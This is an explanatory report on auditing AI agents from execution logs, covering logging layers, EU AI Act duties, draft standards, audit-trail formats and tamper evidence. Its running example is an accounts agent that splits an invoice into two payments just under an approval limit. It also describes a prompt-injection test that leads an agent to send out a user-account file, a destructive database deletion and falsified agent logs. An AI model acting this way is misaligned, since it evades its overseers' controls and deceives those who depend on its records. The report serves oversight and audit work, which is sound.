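# Auditing the actions of AI agents: what execution logs show about purpose and accountability

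## What does an agent's log record, and what must an audit decide?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. It may query a database, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill, often taking many steps without a person confirming each one. Organisations give agents whole workflows, which are recurring tasks with a purpose and rules, such as paying supplier invoices. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them.

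While an agent runs, the software around it writes an execution log, a time-ordered record of what the system did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" broadly to include the instructions and messages that go into the model, the text and tool requests that come out, the replies from outside software, and details such as times and error codes. An auditor reconstructs the agent's behaviour from this evidence, judges it against a standard and assigns responsibility for it.

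An auditor may find it easy to reconstruct what an agent did but hard to judge whether it acted properly. For example, a company's accounts agent may pay up to 10,000 euros without a person's approval. An invoice for 19,600 euros is due today, its terms allow instalments, and the approver is away. The log of the run reads: read invoice, match to order, pay 9,800, pay 9,800. The agent broke no permission, but it may not have kept to the workflow's intent. That intent is what the people responsible for the workflow meant it to achieve and to avoid, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is the part they did write down, in a form that someone can check actions against. Here it includes the 10,000-euro limit, but it may not include the company's reason for having one.

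### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents run variations of it.

1. The agent program assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The program sends the prompt to the language model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to outside software together with its arguments (for instance: pay, supplier's account, 9,800 euros).
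3. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

So the model never touches the bank account. It produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions.

The prompt combines text from several parties. In the OpenAI interface that Codex uses, each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). For example, a developer message might contain a payment limit, and a user message might contain the instruction "clear today's invoices".

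The prompt also doesn't stay complete. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of it in an opaque, encrypted form. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model at step 200 still had everything from steps 1 to 199.

### Which log captures which part

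*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts and tool calls. Any of these parts can produce records, as can the outside tools and the operating system, and different companies may hold those records.

The model provider receives the prompts and returns the outputs. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, including earlier tool calls and results, so a provider that stored these requests would have most of the information available to the model. But the provider may not store them. Bolin describes a zero-data-retention option under which OpenAI keeps a customer's decryption key but not the customer's data. Even a stored tool result is only a copy of what the agent program passed on, so it is not independent evidence that, for example, money moved.

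Most logging happens in the agent framework, the software that runs the loop. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, sort its records into three kinds:

- operational: which function ran, with what arguments, and for how long
- cognitive: prompts, model outputs, and the model's reasoning text where the provider exposes it
- contextual: calls to outside systems such as databases, websites and file stores

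A framework log can be very detailed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research set-up that records the complete context before each model call, the exact request sent to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and working files. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a requested name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

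Common defaults record much less. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets shared formats for monitoring software. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that under its conventions, an agent run, a model call and a tool call each become a "span", or timed step, and the linked spans of a run make up its trace. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the name of the operation and recommend the name of the tool. The arguments and the result are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Instructions, inputs and outputs are also left out by default because of storage cost, regulation and access control. Under these defaults, the trace of the invoice run would show only "read, match, pay, pay", and nobody could tell from it whether the agent had respected the limit.

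The tool keeps its own record. The bank's record would contain two transfers of 9,800 euros, with times, account numbers and a status for each. The agent program does not write this record, so it is a useful check on the framework's log, but it establishes only a narrow range of facts. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that a success code, which operators of ordinary web services treat as a sign of health, is no evidence that an agent's action was correct. It also notes that a failure can appear long after its cause. For example, a stale memory entry at step 3 may not produce a visible error until step 18.

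The operating system can record which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make. Zheng and colleagues want these records because framework logs are incomplete. A framework may log one successful "execute script" call while the script takes other actions that never pass through the framework. The operating system records those actions, but not their purpose.

Their tool, AgentSight, combines the two views. It intercepts the agent's traffic with the model and links it to system events in three ways: by tracing which program launched which, by timing (within 100 to 500 milliseconds), and by finding the same file name or command in both. In one test, a staged and blatant attack, the researchers told a coding agent to build a project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent read a system file listing the machine's user accounts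 and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model flagged them as inconsistent with the agent's stated task. *AgentSpy* (2026) also records at system level, inside an isolated environment where the agent runs. Two modest payments through an approved tool would probably not stand out at that level.

Joining logs takes work even within one layer. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes five cooperating agents that each write a separate log, so following a request across them means joining the logs of every agent it reached. More logging also does not guarantee the right evidence. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly hold inputs, outputs and timings, but less often hold the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. They add that later analysis cannot faithfully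 recover what was not recorded at the time.

### The three questions of an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor must establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. For a workflow, the question of compliance widens to whether the action fitted the workflow's intent, which written policy covers only in part.

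A good log may settle the factual question of what happened. In the invoice case it does, because it records the two payments, their amounts and their order.

Fit is harder to check, though the check can be mechanical for written rules. For a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval", Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log lacks a field needed to tell which, making the rule undecidable from the record. The 10,000-euro limit is decidable only if the log contains amounts rather than just "pay, pay".

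*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a judgement about what a person meant can only be an estimate, unlike a budget check, which can give a definite answer. It therefore recommends that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score for how well the action fits the user's intent, openly marked as uncertain. Nobody can validate that score, but the paper replies that reporting it at least lets the user see the uncertainty. That seems right for the invoice. A finance director would be better served by being told that it was within the limit but might not be what they wanted than by a green tick. The trade publication TechTarget similarly complains that dashboards can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

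Who answers for the action is often the least documented of the three. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes on agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools through which the agent acted, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But someone who knows that an agent called a piece of software may still not know who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list fields for the agent's name, version, conversation and model, but none for the person who authorised the run. In the invoice case, those who might answer for the action include the employee who started the run, whoever wrote the limit, and the firm that supplied the agent. Their legal responsibility is a separate question.

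Auditing means answering these questions. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit, a requirement Nian and colleagues break into five conditions. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action and bear its consequences. Nian and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. But auditability doesn't guarantee accountability, since a company can keep excellent logs of an agent even if nobody has to answer for its actions.

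Monitoring and debugging use the same logs as auditing, but for different purposes. Monitoring follows a system as it runs, to raise an alarm or block an action. Debugging looks for the cause of a fault so that someone can repair it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) likewise separates debugging and the prevention of unsafe actions from audit, which reconstructs a run for review and accountability. In the invoice run, an alarm for single payments above 10,000 euros does not go off. An engineer finds nothing to repair, since every call succeeded, but an auditor still has to review the run.

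### Whose intent?

An auditor who asks whether an action fitted the intent may have at least four intents to consider. The workflow's designer chose its steps and limits for a purpose. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, has policies and obligations that extend beyond any single workflow. The user who makes a request wants a particular result. The agent also has a working goal, in the limited sense of the objective that its actions pursue in a given run.

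*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) ranks the first two sources, the deployer and the designer. Organisational intent, meaning the deployer's policies and legal duties, comes first. Next comes role intent, the responsibilities and escalation paths of the agent's job, and then developer intent, the purpose built into the agent's instructions and tools. Role and developer intent together correspond roughly to the designer's intent. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves unspecified, but it cannot permit what a higher one prohibits. The user's request is not ranked. It may be legitimate, mistaken or hostile, so Copty and colleagues judge it against the other sources. On this account, an agent can violate its purpose without exceeding its permissions.

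Other researchers choose a different reference point. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the user's current request, because fixed rules may allow a tool call that the request does not. *Bounded Agents* (2026) relies on a task statement made in advance by whoever starts the session, and it separates what an actor is permitted to do from what is relevant to that task.

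The verdict can depend on whose criteria the audit applies. Suppose an employee told the accounts agent to get the invoice paid today. The employee got what they asked for, but a finance director who wanted a second person to look at every large bill did not. Wang and colleagues observe more generally that the same run may satisfy one set of criteria and violate another.

The agent's working goal can differ from all of these. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that is assigned to fix a storage overflow and issues a command to delete the production database. The same command is consistent with two explanations. The agent may still have been trying to free up space, in which case its objective was intact but the action went far beyond what that objective authorised. Or it may have abandoned the repair and adopted data destruction as its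 new objective.

Ordinary office conditions can produce such conflicts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists situations that push an agent to exceed its authority. An instruction may specify an outcome but not its extent, or contain a phrase that can reasonably be read in two ways. A standing setting may conflict with a current instruction. The compliant route may be feasible but take more steps than an unauthorised shortcut.

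Much of this could apply to the invoice. "Up to 10,000 euros" might mean per payment or per invoice. The approval limit was a reason to wait for the approver, while the due date was a reason to pay sooner. Waiting was slower, and the log does not show whether anyone else could have approved the payment that day. The instalment terms establish that the supplier would accept the money in parts, but not that the company wanted to send two parts within one run. The four entries do not settle whether the agent kept to the workflow's intent.

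## What do laws and technical standards require agents to log?

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers and users of some AI systems to keep logs, but lets them decide most of what the logs contain. Technical standards and logging formats specify more, mainly which action occurred and which component took it. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably falls outside the Act's logging duties, and the more detailed formats are voluntary.

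### The AI Act's three duties

The duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment and products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be built so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists what the records must help with: detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring by the provider (the party that supplies the system) after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use.

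Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, such as recruitment agents, the provider must work out which events to log.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Each party is responsible only for logs under its own control. For an agent, this can mean that one company holds the framework's log, another holds the prompts and a bank holds the payment record, and the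 three articles do not require anyone to combine these records.

### Which systems, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed all three duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were delayed because the standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

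Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would probably fall into one of these categories, but one that pays a supplier's bill does not obviously do so. The regulation removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to add matching ones, including the provider's duty to keep logs, to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

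If a system was lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For agents, the exemption may depend on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant design change.

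### The two logging standards

Two documents are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international text on logging in AI systems generally. EN 18229-1 is a European text that refers to it and ties logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, with the technical work done internationally and the alignment with the law done in Europe.

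CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that the European standards bodies circulated, describes a log entry with five possible components:

- a timestamp
- a source identifier, for the component, system, user or observer that generated the entry
- a code for the type of event, such as an error or a user override
- the content itself, such as inputs, outputs or error traces
- a label for severity or priority

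The draft groups the triggers for a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. According to VDE's summary of the draft, an entry must contain error details, the handling of the error (retries, fallbacks, escalation), timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An annex gives a fuller information model, but only as an example. The required fields are useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but every call in the invoice run succeeded, so the error fields would be empty.

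Beyond that, the draft requires an organisation to consider risk when it chooses which events to detect, which of them count as relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The organisation must also explain and justify those criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits it sets for privacy or storage. An auditor can then hold the organisation to its stated criteria. For example, if the log has no payment amounts, the documentation should include the reason.

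CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is more specific about what the log is for. It defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The account must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. How long logs must be kept can depend on the kind of harm. Where harm would be irreversible, they must be kept until someone can identify and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

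The draft takes its definition of "intended purpose" from the Act, which limits it to the use that the *provider* intends, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For an accounts agent, that might be "processing and paying supplier invoices". Two payments of 9,800 euros fall within that purpose, regardless of what the finance director intended the approval limit to do. The draft also defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only if it can lead to one of those. A developer could therefore follow the draft carefully and still not log what an auditor needs to judge the split payment.

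When Smith wrote on 5 June 2026, neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor EN 18229-1 had the legal effect its drafters intend. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and EN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, now uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the ISO text as a final draft. The year in DIN's designation suggests that publication was due in 2026 but does not establish that ISO has published the standard.

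The catalogue entry for EN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the first logging duties apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft that passes the comment stage can skip the formal vote, in which case the comments are held for the next version. Once published, a standard must still be referenced in the Official Journal before it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a system built to the standard meets the matching legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard before submitting it for that reference.

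### Guidance and formats written for agents

The AI Act and its standards cover AI systems of every kind, from face matching to credit scoring. Guidance aimed at agents is newer and has no legal force. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents has ten principles, including separate ones for auditability, traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. Separating them seems right, because a company may be able to trace every payment to a particular agent and still have no evidence that a person approved any of them.

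Bengio and colleagues write that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs. They place no such duty on a cloud platform that holds a vital part of the record, unless it is also a provider or deployer.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are voluntary. Besides the fields already described, they include fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), the identifier of a tool call, the type of any error, and a free-text description of the agent. The opt-in messages may include the model's reasoning text. Most of these fields help engineers find out why a run was slow, expensive or broken.

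Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format designed for audit instead. Every entry must have:

- its own identifier, a timestamp and a session identifier
- the agent's identifier and version
- the type of action, details of the action and its outcome
- a "trust level" from L0 to L4
- the identifier of the previous entry and a hash of it

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so later changes to an entry can be detected. The trust level grades how well the agent has proved its identity, so a high level does not mean that anyone allowed the agent to make a payment.

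The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Its first page lists "Standards Track", the status Sharif hopes it will reach. The version of 29 March 2026 expired on 29 September 2026. It gives a superseded date for the AI Act, August 2026, wrongly places the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 12, and presents the minimum log contents for biometric systems as if they applied to every high-risk system. Its compliance checklist is therefore not reliable proof that a company complies with the Act.

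The table compares what each text provides for. A dash means no such field is listed. The ISO/IEC 24970 column combines the 2025 draft's description of an entry with VDE's summary of the required information.

| | AI Act and EN 18229-1 draft | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Event code | Operation name required, tool name recommended | Action type and tool name required |
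| Arguments | Inputs behind biometric matches, otherwise open | Possible content | Opt-in | Hash required |
| Result | Open | Possible content; error details required | Opt-in | Outcome label required; hash of the tool's reply in a separate entry |
| Identity | People who verify biometric matches | Component; user where privacy permits | Agent name and version | Agent identifier and version required |
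| Authority | – | – | – | Type of credential and policy reference, both optional |
| Stated purpose | – | – | Description of the agent, optional | – |
| Reasons | – | Notes, optional | Only within opt-in messages | Hash, optional |
| Human approval | Verification of biometric matches | Human intervention triggers an entry | – | Overrides and escalations |
| Tamper evidence | Clause on log protection | Integrity protection required, method open | – | Hash chain required, signature optional |

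The rows for authority and stated purpose are nearly empty. OpenTelemetry's agent description is the closest to a stated purpose, but it applies to the agent in general, not to a particular run. A description such as "Pays supplier invoices" would fit a run that bypassed the approval limit as well as one that respected it.

### The second payment as a log entry

Here is the second payment of 9,800 euros as a tool call in Sharif's format. The identifiers are invented and the hashes shortened.

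```json
{
  "record_id": "3f0c9a52-7d1e-4b86-9c40-2a6be1d5f708",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T15:42:07.310Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:accounts.example",
  "agent_version": "1.4.0",
  "session_id": "b81d4e07-52fa-4c3b-8e69-d07a9f1c6324",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "pay_supplier",
    "parameters_hash": "5be2c1...",
    "authorization": "bearer_token"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
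  "trust_level": "L2",
  "parent_record_id": "90e7b6d4-1c25-4f3a-a8d2-6b54c0e9137f",
  "prev_hash": "c07f19..."
}
```

An auditor can learn from this which agent called the payment tool, when, and that the call succeeded. Several things are missing:

- **The amount, the payee and the invoice.** They exist only as a hash. An auditor who obtains the original arguments can confirm that they match, but the hash alone doesn't reveal them. On this entry, compliance with the 10,000-euro limit is undecidable.
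- **The person behind the payment.** A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. The entry does not identify who started the run or who gave the agent the power to pay.
- **Approval.** The format has an optional field for a person who overrides or intervenes in an action, and an entry type for passing a matter to a person. It has no specific field for "approved by", so an auditor cannot tell from the blank whether approval was unnecessary, missing or simply unlogged.
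- **The reason for paying in two parts, and the purpose of the limit.**

Optional entries would help a little. Before the payment, the agent software could log a "decision" with a reference to the governing policy, a confidence score, the number of alternatives considered and a hash of the reasoning. In Sharif's own example, a transfer of 500 pounds, such an entry includes the amount. It appears in a field for the estimated cost of an action, whose suggested sub-costs include computing and tokens. A company that did the same would at least have 9,800 in its log twice. The example also lacks an entry for the payment tool's reply, although it includes the call to the tool.

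### How much should a company record?

The best argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance what an audit will need. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this can change afterwards. EN 18229-1 therefore has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, although reassessment improves only future logs.

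Good log design weakens the objection that logs take too much storage. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 entries a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes for a year, before compression, and that hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per entry. Those entries contain hashes in place of content. Full prompts are much larger because each request repeats the conversation so far. If each of *n* steps adds *k* bytes, storing every request in full takes *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 bytes. For 200 steps of 2 kilobytes each, that is about 40 megabytes for a single run. Storing each new item once takes 0.4 megabytes, but the log must then also show when the program shortened the conversation.

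Privacy is a harder problem. An invoice may name a sole trader and include their bank details, and the emails an agent reads may contain almost anything. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail and requires anyone who needs them to keep them in a separate store with access controls. An audit of the split payment would then depend on that store. But the store is optional and intended for debugging, so a company could follow the format exactly and keep no readable arguments.

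A hash does not always hide the original data. Counting in cents, there are only a million possible payments of up to 10,000 euros, so someone who knew the supplier's account number and the layout of the arguments could hash every one and find the match in seconds. Sharif accepts that hashed entries may still contain personal data, and requires companies to answer erasure requests within 30 days by replacing the entry with a marker. The marker keeps the time and the type of action, but the name of the tool is deleted with the rest of the content. Someone reviewing the run later could tell that the agent had called a tool, but not which one.

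Trade secrets justify restricting who reads a log more than they justify not keeping one. An agent's log can expose supplier prices, internal rules and the standing instructions that its developer regards as valuable. Under the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, as VDE summarises it, outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. Similarly, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office copy records during an inspection and order a company to retain data for systems under the office's supervision, while the rules on access to the office's case file protect business secrets.

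For the accounts agent, these drawbacks are a reason not to keep every prompt for years, but they barely apply to the few fields that matter most. The amount, payee, invoice number, bank's reply and approver's role would add perhaps a few hundred bytes per payment, and most of that information is already in the company's books. Keeping these fields readable under restricted access, and storing full prompts separately for a shorter period, would make it possible to check the 10,000-euro limit with little further loss of privacy. The agent's reasoning is a harder case because it can be long, may repeat personal data from anything the agent has read, and is of uncertain value as evidence.

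## When is a log complete and trustworthy enough to audit?

An auditor of the invoice run needs the right fields in the log and a good reason to believe them. Nian and colleagues derive the specific requirements from the verdict an audit should produce.

### The verdict and its five conditions

They write the verdict as V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding under a stated rule ("comply" or "violate"), *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is the record's protection against later changes. Each part depends on one condition.

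| Part | Condition | How to measure it | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; average share of the needed fields recorded for each | Are both payments there, with their amounts? |
| *c* | Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases (such as retries and approvals) in the log; total length of the missing ones | Did the agent try something else first? |
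| *ν* | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the log can decide | Does the log contain what the approval rule refers to? |
| *r* | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them | Who started the run? |
| *σ* | Evidence integrity | Grade: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed | Could someone have edited the amounts? |

A log can include every action but omit most of the facts an auditor needs about each one. Suppose an auditor needs five facts about each payment: the tool, amount, payee, invoice number and result. The trace "read, match, pay, pay" includes both payments, so it covers 100% of them, but it records only the tool for each, which is 20% of the facts needed.

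Leaving refused actions out of a log can change how later actions look. Perhaps the agent first tried to pay 19,600 euros, was refused, and then paid two halves. The split looks like a way round the limit, but an auditor who can't see the refusal may take it for ordinary use of the instalment terms. Some designs leave refusals out on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes a logging program for agents on personal computers that writes no entry when it rejects an action as outside the agent's permissions. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of them outside its permissions, and the log recorded only the other 15. Zhang notes that security logs normally keep failed attempts because they can reveal probing.

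Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if every measure reaches a threshold that the organisation sets, but they give no guidance on where to set it. A log with enough information to decide 19 of 20 rules scores 95%, even if the remaining rule is the one in dispute.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

The framework covers structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. Its central proposition is that if a rule needs a field that is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable from the record, however many other events the log contains.

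Take the rule "an invoice above 10,000 euros needs approval before the agent pays any of it". Suppose the log records both payments with their amounts, and would have recorded an approval but shows none. It leaves out the invoice total. Two histories fit this log:

- The invoice was for 19,600 euros and the agent paid it in two halves, which violated the rule.
- The invoice was for 9,800 euros and the agent paid it twice by mistake. That is an error, but not a violation of this rule.

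Adding up the payments gives what the company paid, not what it owed. A program that reads only the log gets the same input whether the company complied or not, so it must give the same answer in both cases. Either "comply" or "violate" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". Even ten thousand more entries wouldn't settle the question unless one of them contained the total owed.

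The same gap affects every other rule that refers to the total, such as a ban on overpaying or a requirement that the invoice match the purchase order. The proposition requires a strict reading of "needs", because if the log had shown an approval, the agent would have complied whatever the total was. The proposition also concerns only what the log can settle by itself, so an auditor can still look up the invoice in the company's books.

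### How tamper evidence works

Even a log with every field in it is poor evidence if someone could have edited it unnoticed. The usual protection starts with hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a simple method for linking them. Each entry stores the previous entry's hash and its own, which the software computes from the entry's content and the previous hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

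Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so here is a toy version with three entries from the invoice run. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the amount in euros and dividing the total by 997. The starting value is 1.

| Entry | Amount | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash if the total is changed to 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoice | 19,600 | 1 | 688 | 858 |
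| 2. Pay | 9,800 | 688 | 221 | 506 |
| 3. Pay | 9,800 | 221 | 699 | 561 |

Suppose someone later changes the invoice total to 9,800, so that the split looks like an accidental double payment. Recomputing entry 1 gives 858, but the stored hash is 688, so the check fails. If the forger replaces the 688 with 858, the check fails at entry 2 instead, because entry 2 still has 688 as its previous hash. To make the chain verify again, the forger has to rewrite every later hash too. The only remaining sign of the change is then that the final hash is 561 instead of 699.

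The toy hash is far too weak for real use. If the forger had chosen a total of 9,630 euros, entry 1 would still have hashed to 688, and the hash check would have missed the change. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use, is designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

Deleting entry 3 is an easier forgery. The shortened chain contains only one payment, ends in 221, and still passes verification. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source where the chain should end.

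Signatures make a log harder to rewrite. The signer computes a signature from an entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't produce a new one. A keyed hash works similarly, but uses the same secret key for writing and checking. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs protected by keyed hashes. The attacks changed a field, deleted the middle entry, swapped two entries, forged a hash, or forged one and copied it into the next entry. The check caught every attempt, but the attacker didn't have the key, and none of the attacks cut entries off the end. A company that holds the key to its own log can rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

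The remedy is anchoring, which means lodging the latest hash with an outside party. If the company had lodged 699 on the day of the payments, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one would match it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to lodge a hash, including trusted timestamping services, public logs like the one for website certificates, and blockchains. The paper notes that an append-only log run by the same organisation may reveal tampering, but still requires people to trust that organisation.

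A company that anchors its log once a day can still rewrite that day's entries before anchoring them. Nian and colleagues likewise note that signing an old log cannot certify that nobody changed it before it was signed. The highest of their grades for evidence integrity is "signed", so a log can earn it without an outside anchor.

Zhang's program builds a tree by hashing each log entry, then combining the hashes in pairs until a single root remains. Someone who has the root needs only 14 more hashes, or 448 bytes, to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries. This could help a supplier who disputes one payment and has no right to see the others. When Zhang edited the third of five entries directly in the database, the check against the original root failed. But someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree, so Zhang recommends publishing the roots elsewhere.

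A chained log can be designed to let a company delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the encrypted content of an old entry but keeps the row, so the links can still be verified.

### What an intact chain leaves unproved

An intact, anchored chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the anchoring, but the entries may have been false when the software wrote them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the agent software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

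Records can also be unreliable without sabotage. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of 365 unaltered records from five agents, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, but a reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was one of them.

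Close reading is a weak safeguard against altered records. Dai and colleagues made small, careful changes to 115 records and asked language models and people to spot them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. A majority vote of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

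The researchers got much better results by keeping a second record, a ledger outside the agent software that recorded the agent's actions and its traffic with the model. Comparing each log with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. The researchers also had a language model assess the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and a model from another company agreed.

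Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a log cannot show that it is complete. Suppose the accounts agent made a third payment, of 5,000 euros, and its software never logged it. The signed log would be identical to the log of a run with only two payments, so no check that reads only the log could tell the two runs apart. Signatures and anchors don't help, because the software never created an entry for the third payment.

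An outside record can reveal an action missing from an agent's log, though perhaps not who took it. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, a signed agent log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its software may have dropped the log entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't tell which without another record.

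A claim such as "a person approved every large payment" is easier to refute than to support. One genuine large payment with no approval in a complete approvals log refutes it, while supporting it takes evidence that no large payment is missing from the records. Which system recorded the approval also matters. An agent's own interface may log that an employee clicked "confirm", but Zhao and colleagues want a matching permission, naming the exact action, from a separate server, though even that would not show what the employee understood.

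*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Bank statements already provide much of this evidence for payments, but there may be no comparable outside record for an internal database. Figuera acknowledges that a call that never happens produces no receipt, that a service could collude with the company running the agent, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

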